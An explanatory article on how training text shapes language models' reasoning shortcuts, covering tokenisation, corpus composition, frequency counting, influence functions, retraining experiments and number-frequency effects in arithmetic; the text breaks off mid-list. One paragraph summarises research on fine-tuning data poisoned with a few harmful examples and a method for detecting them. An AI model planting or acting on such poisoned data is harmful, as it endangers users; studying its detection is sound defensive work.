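# How training text shapes the reasoning shortcuts of large language models, and why the effect differs between domains

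## What a training corpus is and what a model learns from it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers do not write the prediction rules by hand, but use a training procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit trillions of words of existing text well. This text is the training corpus. Models of this kind answer questions, write software and solve mathematical problems. They also make systematic errors, tending towards common numbers, likely-sounding answers and conclusions that are easy to believe. The corpus is an obvious possible cause of these errors. How much of the pattern it explains, and whether it also explains why a model does better in some subjects than in others, depends on what the model learns from it.

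### Tokens and prediction

Before training, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are pieces drawn from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the average length of an English token as about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. Frequency already matters at this step, because common words tend to get their own token while rare words are split into several. In an example from *The difference between tokens and words* (2025), "trumpet" is one token and "flugelhorn" is four.

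Given a run of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training then looks at the token that actually follows and charges a penalty, the loss, which grows as the probability of that token shrinks. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, use the standard formula, which for a document x comes to

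loss(x) = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the document's t-th token and p is the probability the model gave it. With logarithms to base 2, a model that gave the right token a probability of one half pays 1 bit, and a model that gave it one in a hundred pays 6.6. The training procedure changes the parameters in small steps so that the average loss over the corpus falls. Nothing in the formula refers to truth or to sound reasoning. A false sentence that occurs in the corpus counts for as much as a true one.

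### The stages of training

Developers train language models in stages, using different text in each. OLMo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because the institute released the data, the code and many checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretraining used as many as 5.9 trillion tokens of mostly natural text. Midtraining added 100 billion tokens of selected and synthetic material, and a further short stage taught the model to handle long documents. These stages produce a base model, which continues text but does not reliably behave as an assistant.

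Post-training changes the base model's behavior. The OLMo 3 team trained the base model on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. In mathematics and code, answers can be checked automatically. The results included an ordinary assistant and a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of steps before it answers.

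The training stages overlap more than their names suggest. About a fifth of OLMo 3's midtraining mix is synthetic mathematics, another fifth is code, and some 8% is written-out reasoning, much of it generated by other models. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that NVIDIA included synthetic instruction-style data in the pretraining corpus itself. So a researcher who finds a bias in a recent base model cannot assume that it came from ordinary human writing.

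### What open corpora contain

Many developers release a model's parameters but keep its training data private, so most of what researchers know about corpora comes from the few open recipes. The table compares OLMo 3's pretraining mix with that of the first and longest stage of SmolLM3, a small model from the company Hugging Face. *SmolLM3* reports that this stage used 8 trillion of the 11.2 trillion tokens. The shares come from Yamaguchi and colleagues.

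| Source of text | OLMo 3, pretraining | SmolLM3, first stage |
|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 76.1% | 79.8% |
| Academic PDFs | 13.6% | at most 5.2%, together with books and encyclopaedias |
| Code | 6.9% | 12.0% |
| Mathematics | 3.4% (2.56% web pages, 0.86% scientific papers in LaTeX) | 3.0% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | no separate figure |

Developers choose these shares. The OLMo 3 team began with 252.6 billion web documents, cut them to 38.8 billion with filters such as spam, length and language, and then removed duplicates, which left 9.7 billion. They then deliberately repeated the best pages, with up to seven copies of each. Code grew from 137 billion tokens in their pool to 409 billion in the final mix, and mathematical web pages grew from 34 billion to 152 billion. The frequency of a phrase in training can therefore differ a good deal from its frequency on the web,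 which in turn differs from how often the thing it describes happens in the world.

The table also doesn't give shares by subject, and a subject such as chemistry appears in web pages, PDFs and encyclopaedias. The OLMo 3 team sorted its web text into 24 topics and gave science, mathematics and software far more weight than they had in the raw pool, but a topic such as "Science, Math, and Technology" is still very broad.

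Open corpora also overlap. The developers of Soofi S, a German-English model, built most of its corpus from NVIDIA's published data and added text from the OLMo 3 pools and other sources. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that outsiders can reconstruct about 99% of the corpus. This openness is good for research, but the overlap means that two open models with the same bias may not be independent pieces of evidence.

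### Why prediction absorbs frequencies

Suppose the words "fish and" occur 100 times in a corpus, 80 times before "chips" and 20 times before "rice", and nothing else in the context helps predict the next word. A model that gives the two continuations probabilities of 80% and 20% has an average loss of 0.72 bits. An even split gives a loss of 1 bit, and putting 99% on "chips" gives 1.34 bits, because the loss is large each of the 20 times "rice" appears. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the corpus. Models learn co-occurrence, the tendency of two terms to appear near each other, for the same reason. If "nurse" is more common in passages that mention a hospital, a model lowers its loss by raising the probability of "nurse" whenever "hospital" has appeared.

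Real models' predictions do follow such statistics, most closely early in training. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined 1,418 model instances, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They tried to predict the probability each one gave to a word from three quantities: how common the word is, how often it follows the few words before it, and how close it is in meaning to its context. At the peak, early in training, these accounted for 86 to 98% of the variation, depending on the model. After the very first steps, they never accounted for less than half. The models' predictions followed single-word frequency most closely at first and longer sequences later, and this shift was more complete in the larger models. Even late in training, the models gave common words more probability than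 the longer sequences warranted.

That remaining pull towards the common word is the most suggestive part of the finding about shortcuts. But the finding covers only next-word probabilities in base models that are small by current standards, and half the variation in those probabilities can't be equated with half of a model's reasoning.

### Why prediction can also produce rules

There are 81 million ways to add two four-digit numbers. A model that only memorized the sums in its training text could not predict the others, whereas learning to add and carry would let it predict all of them. When text follows a rule, learning the rule lowers the loss on more text than memorizing cases can, and it uses less of the model's capacity.

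A large language model can memorise only a small fraction of its training corpus. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings, which have no general patterns to learn and can only be memorised, and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 3.6 gigabytes, whereas a corpus of 15 trillion tokens takes up roughly 7 terabytes. This extrapolation is rough, since their largest model had 1.5 billion parameters. On real text, their models memorised particular samples until their capacity was full and then shifted towards learning general patterns.

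Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, give a cleaner demonstration with division on a "clock" of p numbers, where p is prime. On a clock of 7, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 2 times 5 is 10, which wraps round to 3. They trained small models on half of all possible divisions and tested them on the other half. For p = 113, the training half has 6,328 cases, which take about 43,000 bits to store as a list. Their models held about 0.785 bits per parameter, so storing the list would need some 55,000 parameters. The smallest models that got nearly everything right, including the unseen cases, were slightly below that size. The saving is modest, but a list of the training cases could not have given them the answers to the unseen half. Somewhat larger models had room for the list but still learned the rule without memorising the list first, apparently because the rule was quicker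 to learn. The largest models memorised first and generalised later, a delay called grokking.

A model can also learn grammar-like structure from its training text. In *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026), a model was trained on an artificial language. At one stage, it gave some sequences it had not seen a higher probability than some it had. The unseen words it ranked higher all belonged to the right category for their position, so it had learned the categories as well as the examples.

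Some parts of a corpus follow rules, as correct spelling does, but others are arbitrary, such as birthdays, which cannot be worked out from other people's birthdays. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive a bound on errors for such facts. If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear exactly once, a base model can be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the corpus contains no errors. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already contrasted arbitrary facts with systematic ones such as arithmetic, for which there is no such statistical reason to err. Models can still fail on tasks that follow a simple rule, such as counting letters. When asked in 2025 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. A model that receives words as tokens does not receive their letters directly.

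### Heuristics, cognitive biases and content effects

Psychology supplies most of the vocabulary for patterned errors. A heuristic is a shortcut that gives an answer without the full calculation or inference. Asked whether Cambridge or Leicester has more inhabitants, someone may simply pick the more famous name. Fame is a fair guide to size in general, but here it gives the wrong answer, and it will go on failing in the same direction for small famous towns. (Michaelov and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for their three statistics.)

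A cognitive bias is a systematic shift in judgement caused by a feature of the question that should not matter. If patients accept an operation more often when they hear that 90% survive it than when they hear that 10% die, the wording has influenced their decision, since both statements describe the same risk.

The content effect is a bias of this sort in logic, in which the believability of the statements affects whether an argument is judged valid. "All birds have lungs; ducks have lungs; therefore ducks are birds" is an invalid argument with a true conclusion, and it is easy to mistake for a valid one. If "ducks" is replaced with "horses", the argument has the same form, but the flaw is hard to miss.

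### Three claims about where errors come from

The phrase "picked up human biases from its training data" combines three claims about a model: that its errors resemble human errors, that they correlate with frequencies in its training corpus, and that the corpus caused them. Later sections discuss these claims separately because each can be true without the others.

Resemblance between people's and models' answers is the easiest thing to establish, by putting the same questions to both. But it doesn't show where a model's bias came from. People and models may get a misleading question wrong for different reasons, and a model may pick up a bias in post-training.

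Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained the Pythia models, in eight sizes, on public text in a known order. In the models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, accuracy on a task began to correlate with how often its key terms occurred in the corpus, but only after 45% of training. This correlation is hard to interpret on its own. Small numbers, for example, are both more common in text and easier to multiply, so a model could do better on them for either reason.

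A causal claim needs more evidence. Tracing an output back to particular documents narrows the possible causes, but the direct test is to train again on altered text. Biderman and colleagues also did this, on a modest scale. They repeated the last 7% or 21% of training with most masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones, and measured gender bias fell on a benchmark built to detect it. The pronouns in the corpus therefore affected that bias, but this result does not establish how much of the original bias they explain.

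Likewise, a model that does better in one subject than another has not necessarily read more about it. The larger OLMo 3 base model, with 32 billion parameters, scores 70.8% on the science and mathematics questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of school and university subjects, 78.3% on the humanities and 84.0% on the social sciences, even though its developers deliberately raised the share of science in its corpus. The scores of all twelve base models of roughly this class in the comparison by Ettinger and colleagues follow the same order, which suggests that the science questions are simply harder, perhaps because more of them require a calculation. The amount of text may still matter. OLMo 2, the predecessor at the same size, scored 64.7% on science and mathematics and was slightly ahead of OLMo 3 on the other two groups, so only the subjects that the new mix favoured improved. But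 the team also changed its filtering, its midtraining data and the length of text the model could handle, and the scores alone are not enough to determine which change produced the gain.

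## How researchers link a model's behaviour to its training text

Counting words in a corpus is cheap, but retraining a large model on a changed corpus can cost millions of dollars. Most of the evidence therefore comes from counts and estimates, and most retraining experiments use small models.

### Counting words and phrases

Counting how often a phrase appears in training text requires an open corpus and a fast way to search it. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues built tools for this in *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) and applied them to ten corpora. They found that more than 60% of the documents in the Pile, the corpus used to train the Pythia models, are duplicates, largely because its makers deliberately repeated some sources. About half the documents in RedPajama, another open corpus, are also duplicates. A phrase may therefore have a high count because many people wrote it or because one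 page was copied many times.

Exact search in trillions of tokens usually relies on an index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All occurrences of "fish and chips" are next to each other in the list, so a program can count them by finding just the first and last. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) indexed 5 trillion tokens this way and could count a phrase of any length in under 20 milliseconds on average. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a different index that takes up 7% as much space.

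The infini-gram index can also predict text by finding the longest run of immediately preceding words that occurs in the corpus and looking up what came next. This look-up gave the correct next token in human-written documents a probability above one half 47% of the time, after a filter had removed from the corpus any text that overlapped with those documents. Much ordinary text can therefore be predicted without any rule, so a correct continuation does not by itself show that a model has used one.

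Exact search misses text that has been reworded. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) also accepts similar words, insertions and deletions, and searches 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds. It found benchmark questions in training corpora that earlier tools had missed. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) traces a model's output to training documents by matching the longest word-for-word stretches, so it too can miss reworded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that, on code with renamed variables, OLMoTrace fell far behind a rival method for passages longer than 15 tokens, because every new name broke the match. Even a perfect match shows only that the text was in the training data, and the model might have produced the same words without that document.

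For co-occurrence, a researcher divides the corpus into windows, which may be whole documents or stretches of fixed length, and counts those that contain both terms. Raw counts favour common words, since "the" occurs near almost everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing the count with what chance would produce:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ]

Here p(x) is the share of windows that contain x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. Suppose that out of 1,000,000 windows, 1,000 contain one word, 2,000 contain another and 8 contain both. If the words were unrelated, they would appear together in about 2 windows (1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.002). They appear together four times as often, so their PMI is log₂(4) = 2. A PMI of zero means that two words appear together as often as chance predicts, and a negative PMI means less often. The measure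 is unreliable for rare words because a single coincidence can produce a high score. In the same 1,000,000 windows, two words that appear in 10 windows each and together in only one have a PMI of 13.3.

The choice of window matters too, though sometimes only a little. Training splits documents into sequences of fixed length, so two words in the same document may never appear together in a sequence. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted about 10,000 terms in the training sequences of OLMo, an earlier relative of OLMo 3. The counting took 900 processors about a day. Their counts closely tracked those from whole documents, which were slightly higher.

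PMI and raw counts don't measure what the text asserts. The sentence "Sydney is not the capital of Australia" raises the co-occurrence count for Sydney and Australia just as any other sentence that names both does.

### Correlating counts with behaviour

Researchers ask the model a set of questions, count how often each question's key terms appear in the corpus, and calculate how closely accuracy follows the counts. The result is a correlation coefficient, r, which ranges from −1 to 1. Some studies instead report a performance gap, the difference in accuracy between questions with the most and the least frequent terms. Either number can be large even if frequency has no effect on accuracy, because frequent terms differ from rare ones in other ways.

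| What tends to vary with frequency | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Size of numbers | Small numbers are also easier to calculate with. |
| Tokenisation | A model may fail on a rare word because the tokenizer splits it. |
| Difficulty | People write more about elementary material than about advanced material. |
| Variety of mentions | A famous person appears in more documents, but also in more kinds of document and beside more related facts. |
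| Contamination | Popular test questions are more likely to be in the corpus themselves, along with their answers. |
| Later training | Topics that are common in the corpus may also be common in post-training data, which the count leaves out. |

Partial correlation is the standard way to allow for a confound that the researcher can measure. Take the size of the numbers in an arithmetic question. The researcher fits a straight line that predicts each question's frequency from its size, and another that predicts accuracy from size. The leftovers are the parts of frequency and accuracy that size doesn't explain, and the partial correlation is the correlation between them. With x for frequency, y for accuracy and z for size, it equals

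r(xy·z) = [ r(xy) − r(xz) · r(yz) ] / √[ (1 − r(xz)²) · (1 − r(yz)²) ]

Suppose z is higher for smaller numbers, and frequency correlates with accuracy at 0.6, z with frequency at 0.8 and z with accuracy at 0.7. The numerator is 0.6 − (0.8 × 0.7) = 0.04 and the denominator is about 0.43. The partial correlation between frequency and accuracy is therefore only 0.09, so number size accounts for nearly all of the apparently strong link between them.

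The method removes only the linear effects of confounds that researchers measured, and if they measured difficulty poorly, some of its effect remains. The method can also remove part of the effect of word frequency. A word gets its own token because it is common, so if single tokens help a model, controlling for tokenisation hides one of the ways frequency helps it.

### What a base model's answers measure

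A base model seems well suited to studying the effect of a corpus because post-training has not yet changed its behaviour, but Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers easily misread its answers. Pretraining rewards plausible continuations, which may be wrong. For example, a good textbook sometimes prints a wrong answer to explain the mistake. A base model that continues a multiple-choice question with "C" may be starting such an explanation, but an automatic marking program checks only the letter and records an error.

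The experiment used pairs of short arguments. One prompt states that if Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner, and adds that Ann had lunch. It follows that Sam made dinner. The other prompt keeps the rule but adds instead that Sam made dinner, from which nothing follows about whether Ann had lunch. A model can answer both prompts with a simple text pattern, by picking the name that has appeared only once and repeating the words that followed it. This gives the valid conclusion for the first prompt but a fallacy for the second.

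Chan and colleagues gave 13 base models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, 7,600 prompts with valid arguments and 7,600 with invalid ones. Most of the models followed the pattern on most prompts of both kinds. This behaviour would have looked like logical ability in a test of only the valid arguments, and like a human-like fallacy in a test of only the invalid ones.

The paper's wider conclusion is that findings about base models cannot be assumed to hold for post-trained ones. This is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't test it, because it includes no post-trained models. The boundary between pretraining and post-training is also less sharp now that developers put worked reasoning and instruction-style data into the earlier stages. The paper argues that a pretraining corpus still contains faulty reasoning that nobody has tried to exclude, whereas developers select post-training examples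 for correctness.

The base models' pattern is still relevant to the study of shortcuts, because repeating the clause with the unused name is a heuristic whether or not the model was attempting a logic problem. Researchers go wrong when they treat the pattern as a failed attempt at logic or expect to find it unchanged in an assistant.

### Influence functions

Whereas correlation works with whole classes of questions, an influence function estimates how each training document contributed to a single output. It takes a trained model, a prompt with its answer, and a set of candidate documents. It then gives each document a score, which estimates how much more or less probable the answer would be if the document had carried slightly more weight in training.

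The derivation treats training as a search for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss L over N documents. Now give one document, z, a small extra weight ε. The new parameters are those that minimise

(1/N) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε · L(z, θ)

At a minimum, the gradient (the list of slopes of this sum with respect to each parameter) is zero. It has to stay zero as ε changes, and differentiating that condition at ε = 0 gives

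H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of the document's own loss. H, the Hessian, is a matrix that records how steeply the average loss curves as the parameters move. If f is the log-probability of the answer, the chain rule gives the influence of z on it:

I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Suppose, for example, that a model has a single parameter and the document's gradient is −2, which means that raising the parameter would lower the document's loss. Giving the document more weight therefore raises the parameter. The curvature of the loss on the rest of the corpus limits this change. If the curvature is 4, the parameter rises by 2/4 = 0.5 per unit of extra weight. If the answer's log-probability rises by 3 for each unit of the parameter, the influence is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. In a corpus of 1,000 documents, adding one more copy of the document corresponds to an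 extra weight of 1/1,000 and raises the log-probability by about 0.0015.

Real models have far too many parameters for this calculation. The Hessian has a row and a column for each parameter, so a model with 7 billion parameters would need a matrix with 49 billion billion entries. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It treats the layers as independent and replaces each layer's matrix with a combination of two smaller ones, one summarising the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 16,000 outputs, and therefore 64 million weights, the full matrix would have about 4 million billion entries, while the two smaller ones have 272 million in total. A final correction rescales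 the result to fit the observed gradients better. The calculation also leaves out the attention layers, which pass information between tokens.

Even when the Hessian is quick to calculate, researchers need a gradient for every candidate document. Calculating these for a whole corpus would take about as much compute as pretraining. Grosse and colleagues reduced the compute per question by compressing the questions' gradients and comparing each document with many of them at once. They scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens, with models of up to 52 billion parameters. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) sampled 5 million documents, or 2.5 billion tokens, and could handle about 80 questions per model. They point out that if a model relies on a few rare documents, a sample will probably not contain them.

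A more basic difficulty is that the derivation assumes training reached a single best setting of the parameters. Developers stop training before that point, and many settings may fit equally well. Grosse and colleagues therefore instead estimate the effect of adjusting the trained model to the document while a penalty keeps the model close to its original state. They expect this estimate to miss large reorganisations during training, such as grokking, in which a model switches late from memorising to using a rule. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effect of actually deleting or reweighting examples.

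*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of influence methods on pretraining data. The researchers removed all the sentences they could find with a particular grammatical feature or fact, retrained the model, and kept the test items that only the model with the full corpus got right. Since the removed sentences had evidently taught the model these items, a good influence method should rank them highly. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the right feature. The best figure was 35% for facts and 30% for reflexives such as "himself", although plain keyword search found the reflexives perfectly.

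Many of the apparent misses were still related to the test item. For example, the training sentence "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts learned from Wikipedia, two-thirds of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, and 19% mentioned both. The models were small, trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, but the results suggest treating a list of influential documents as candidates for further testing.

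Influence functions can perform much worse in fine-tuning, a short round of further training on a small dataset. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, fine-tuned three models on ordinary instructions mixed with a few harmful examples, after which nearly all the test prompts produced harmful responses. The planted examples made up between 0.1% and 3.5% of a standard influence function's top-ten results. They made up over 99% with the researchers' own method, which compares the models' internal states instead of parameter changes. This method detects planted examples well, but its score measures similarity and doesn't estimate what would happen without the example. Planted examples are also easier to find than the sources of a habit that a model picked up from millions of ordinary sentences.

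### Changing the training itself

Sindlinger and colleagues' retraining also provides direct evidence of what the removed text had taught the models. One of their tests required the model to prefer "I'm not playing anymore" to "I'm playing anymore". Removing sentences that used words like "anymore" correctly lowered accuracy from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The results for facts were different. The model trained on Wikipedia gave correct answers for 20.5% of the facts its corpus supported, and removing the sentences about those facts lowered this by only 3.2 percentage points. The drop was small partly because mentions of very common names had to stay in the corpus, and because a model can also guess well from similar cases. Some answers improved. The model had previously got the capital of the Czech Republic wrong, but it correctly gave Prague once Warsaw was no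 longer a competing answer.

Deleting text from the training data may have little effect either because the text did not matter or because other text taught the model the same thing. In an earlier experiment that Sindlinger and colleagues describe, Misra and Mahowald removed phrases built like "a beautiful five days", and the model still learned the pattern from related phrases. Oba and colleagues, however, found that models learned to use invented words from direct examples but not from indirect ones. It is hard to predict how much indirect evidence will help.

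Deletion also makes the corpus smaller and shifts its mix of topics, so a fair comparison requires removing the same amount of random text from the other model's corpus. Ruis and colleagues did this with fine-tuning data and found that removing the documents with the highest influence scores reduced accuracy significantly more than removing the same number at random. Repeated runs also matter, because two models trained on the same text from different random starting points will differ somewhat. Sindlinger and colleagues had the resources for only one run per condition.

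Other experiments change the order or combination of training stages. In cross-tuning, researchers give two base models each other's post-training data and see whether a bias depends on the base model or the data. This shows which stage a bias comes from, but not which documents. Studying checkpoints takes even less compute if the developer has released them. Checkpoints show when a behaviour appeared and, with counts for each part of training, what the model had been trained on by then. But many things change between two checkpoints, so a behaviour that grows along with a count may be growing for another reason.

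### Models with secret corpora

Most developers of widely used models keep their training corpora secret, so researchers have to estimate the contents. One approach is to count how often words and phrases appear in a similar open corpus. Elazar and colleagues list corpora alongside the models trained on them, and mark several pairs as inexact. For example, OpenWebText reconstructs the data for OpenAI's GPT-2, and RedPajama reconstructs the data for Meta's first LLaMA. A substitute is probably good enough to show that "Paris" is more common than "Ouagadougou", but it is much less reliable for rare phrases, or for sources that a developer filtered or repeated.

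Search-engine hits are a weaker substitute for the training text. They come from the current web, not the text a developer selected some years ago, and a query may match pages the researcher did not intend. *Quantum Bose-Einstein Statistics for Indistinguishable Concepts in Human Language* (2021) notes that Google also looks for associated words unless the user chooses a verbatim search.

Merullo and colleagues tried to infer training-text frequencies from the model itself. As a model processes a sentence, it represents each token as a long list of numbers. Given "Miles Davis plays the", the model turns its representation of Miles Davis into one that produces "trumpet". For some relations, such as the one between musicians and their instruments, a single formula, Ws + b, does this well for nearly every pair, where s is the representation of the first term. For each of 24 factual relations,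 the team fitted such a formula to eight examples. They then measured how often it gave the same answer as the model and how often they could use it to change the model's answer to a chosen one.

The formula tended to change answers more successfully when the two terms of a relation occurred together more often in the corpus, with a correlation of 0.82. In the OLMo model with 7 billion parameters, the formula worked almost perfectly once the terms of a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times on average, even early in training. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and about 4,000 for an OLMo model with 1 billion.

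They then did the reverse, training a statistical model to predict the counts from these measurements. To simulate an undisclosed corpus, they fitted the statistical model on one language model and tested it on the other, whose counts it had not seen. They treated a prediction as correct if it was within a factor of ten of the true count. The table compares the statistical model with predictions based only on the probability and accuracy of the language model's answers, and with always guessing the average.

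| Quantity predicted | Tested on | With the internal measurements | From answers only | Guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of a term | GPT-J | 65% | 42% | 31% |
| Frequency of a term | OLMo | 49% | 41% | 41% |
| Co-occurrence of two terms | GPT-J | 76% | 66% | 57% |
| Co-occurrence of two terms | OLMo | 68% | 60% | 67% |

The internal measurements clearly help predict how common a term is in GPT-J's corpus. For co-occurrence, the improvement over guessing is small, and on OLMo there is almost none. Individual errors can be very large. The method estimated that the constellation Boötes occurs 974,550 times, but the true count is 2,817. Princess Diana occurs 27,094 times, but the method estimated 5,826 when the researchers asked about Prince William's mother and 131 when they asked about Prince Harry's.

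Estimates this rough might show whether a model's training text contained a lot about a subject or very little, but they cannot replace counts in a study of shortcuts. They contain errors, and the method infers that a term is common partly from how well the model handles facts about it. A researcher who then used the estimate to explain why the model handles those facts well would be guaranteed to find some correlation. The method also needs access to a model's parameters, which the developers of most leading commercial models do not release.

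## Number frequencies and errors in arithmetic

Arithmetic is convenient for testing whether the training corpus affects a model's reasoning. The right answer follows from a rule, so how often the numbers in a question appear in text should not affect the model's accuracy, and that frequency is easy to measure.

### Common numbers and higher accuracy

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, ran the best-known test on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile. They counted every whole number of up to six digits in the Pile and asked the model questions such as "What is 24 times 18?", with the first number below 100 and the second between 1 and 50. Because GPT-J is a base model, most prompts began with a few solved examples to show what kind of answer to give.

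The researchers averaged the model's accuracy over all the questions that shared a first number, ranked these numbers by frequency and calculated a performance gap:

Δ = accuracy on the most frequent 10% − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

For conversions between units of time, they ranked the numbers by how often each appeared within five words of the unit.

| Task | Accuracy, 2 examples | Gap (points) | Accuracy, 16 examples | Gap (points) |
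|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 35.9% | 77.6 | 40.9% | 73.3 |
| Addition | 88.2% | 16.8 | 88.6% | 16.4 |
| Years to months | 21.8% | 58.0 | 56.7% | 58.7 |
| Decades to years | 76.5% | 38.8 | 100% | 0 |

The gap has to be small when a model gets nearly everything wrong or nearly everything right. With no examples, GPT-J converted only 1% of years to months correctly, and the gap was zero. With four examples, it converted 96.7% of decades to years correctly, and the gap was only 2.9 points. High accuracy does not fully explain that small gap, which would have been about 33 points if all the errors had involved the rarest tenth of the numbers. Turning decades into years only requires adding a zero at the end, so the model had probably picked up the rule. Addition fits this explanation too, since an accuracy of 88.2% left room for a far larger gap than 16.8 points.

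The gap between common and rare numbers sometimes grew as accuracy improved. In another version of the test, Razeghi and colleagues replaced "plus" with the symbol "#", so the model had to infer the operation from the examples. As the number of examples rose from 2 to 16, accuracy rose from 7.8% to 26.2%, mostly through gains on common numbers, and the gap grew from 18.1 to 38.5 points.

Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim, and number size is a confound. The most common numbers below 100 are probably mostly small or round, so the multiplication gap partly compares questions like 2 × 37 with questions like 83 × 37. The difference of more than 20 points in accuracy between 24 and 23 suggests that size is not the whole explanation, but this is a single pair chosen as an illustration, and 24 may be easier to multiply for other reasons. Even the "rare" numbers in the test occurred millions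 of times in the Pile, so the model had many chances to learn about them and may instead have lacked particular multiplication facts. The gap was larger, at 89.9 points, when the researchers ranked questions by how often the first number appeared near the correct answer, but that ranking also depends on size because smaller answers are more common in text.

Biderman and colleagues repeated the multiplication test on checkpoints of the Pythia models, counting only the text that each checkpoint had already been trained on. These are the gaps in points, with four examples in the prompt:

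| Share of training completed | 160 million parameters | 1 billion | 2.8 billion | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 45% | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 100% | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

All the models were trained on the same text in the same order, so differences in the corpus cannot explain why only the larger ones developed a wide gap in accuracy between common and rare numbers. The small models could rarely multiply any numbers correctly. The larger ones learned to multiply some numbers long before others, but the checkpoints cannot show whether this was because those numbers were more frequent in the text or because they were easier to multiply.

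### Training on different numbers

Experiments that change the training numbers can separate the effect of frequency from that of difficulty. *Learning the greatest common divisor* (2023) describes small models trained only to find the largest number that divides two others. When the training numbers were drawn evenly from the range up to a million, about nine in ten had six digits, and accuracy was between 61% and 97%, depending on the base used to write the numbers. When numbers of each length were equally common, accuracy rose to between 94% and 99%. The test questions stayed the same, and most involved large numbers. The change in number frequency therefore caused the improvement, but it did so because practice on small numbers made the models better at large ones, which is different from a model doing best on the numbers it has seen most.

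Making rare cases more common in the training data does not always improve performance. *Transformers know more than they can tell* (2025) reports on models trained to predict Collatz sequences, in which each even number is halved and each odd number is tripled and increased by one. The models struggled with numbers whose binary form ends in a long run of 1s, and these numbers were rare in training. When the training set contained many more of them, performance did not improve and in several cases fell, so the numbers were evidently hard as well as rare.

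Both experiments used models trained only on arithmetic. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead trained models with 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of web pages. In one version of the text, they replaced every number with one drawn at random, in proportion to how often each number had appeared in the original. The number 7 was then as common as before, but its placement no longer depended on the surrounding text.

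When the model was trained on the original text, a simple classifier could usually predict from its internal representation of a number whether the number was odd or even, and what its last digit was. The classifier scored 96 for odd or even and 85 for the last digit, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. When the model was trained on the randomised numbers, the classifier did no better than chance. From frequencies alone, the model learned which numbers were common but gained no usable information about their values, which required training on numbers in context. The experiment did not test the model's answers to sums, so it cannot show how much frequency affects accuracy.

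### Benford's law and small digits

Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, looked at the frequency of single digits. In many collections of real-world numbers, such as populations and financial records, small first digits are the most common. Benford's law gives the probability that a number begins with the digit d:

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, 30.1% of numbers begin with 1 and 4.6% begin with 9. Growth is one reason for the pattern. A town of 1,000 people has to double before its population begins with a 2, but a town of 9,000 has to grow by only a ninth before its population begins with a 1.

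Shao and colleagues counted digits in Olmo-mix-1124, the 22.4-terabyte corpus used to train OLMo 2, and found that the frequencies closely followed Benford's law. They then built a test from seven kinds of problem:

- addition and subtraction
- multiplication
- division
- working out the value of a function
- finding a root to the nearest whole number
- solving an equation with one unknown
- continuing a sequence

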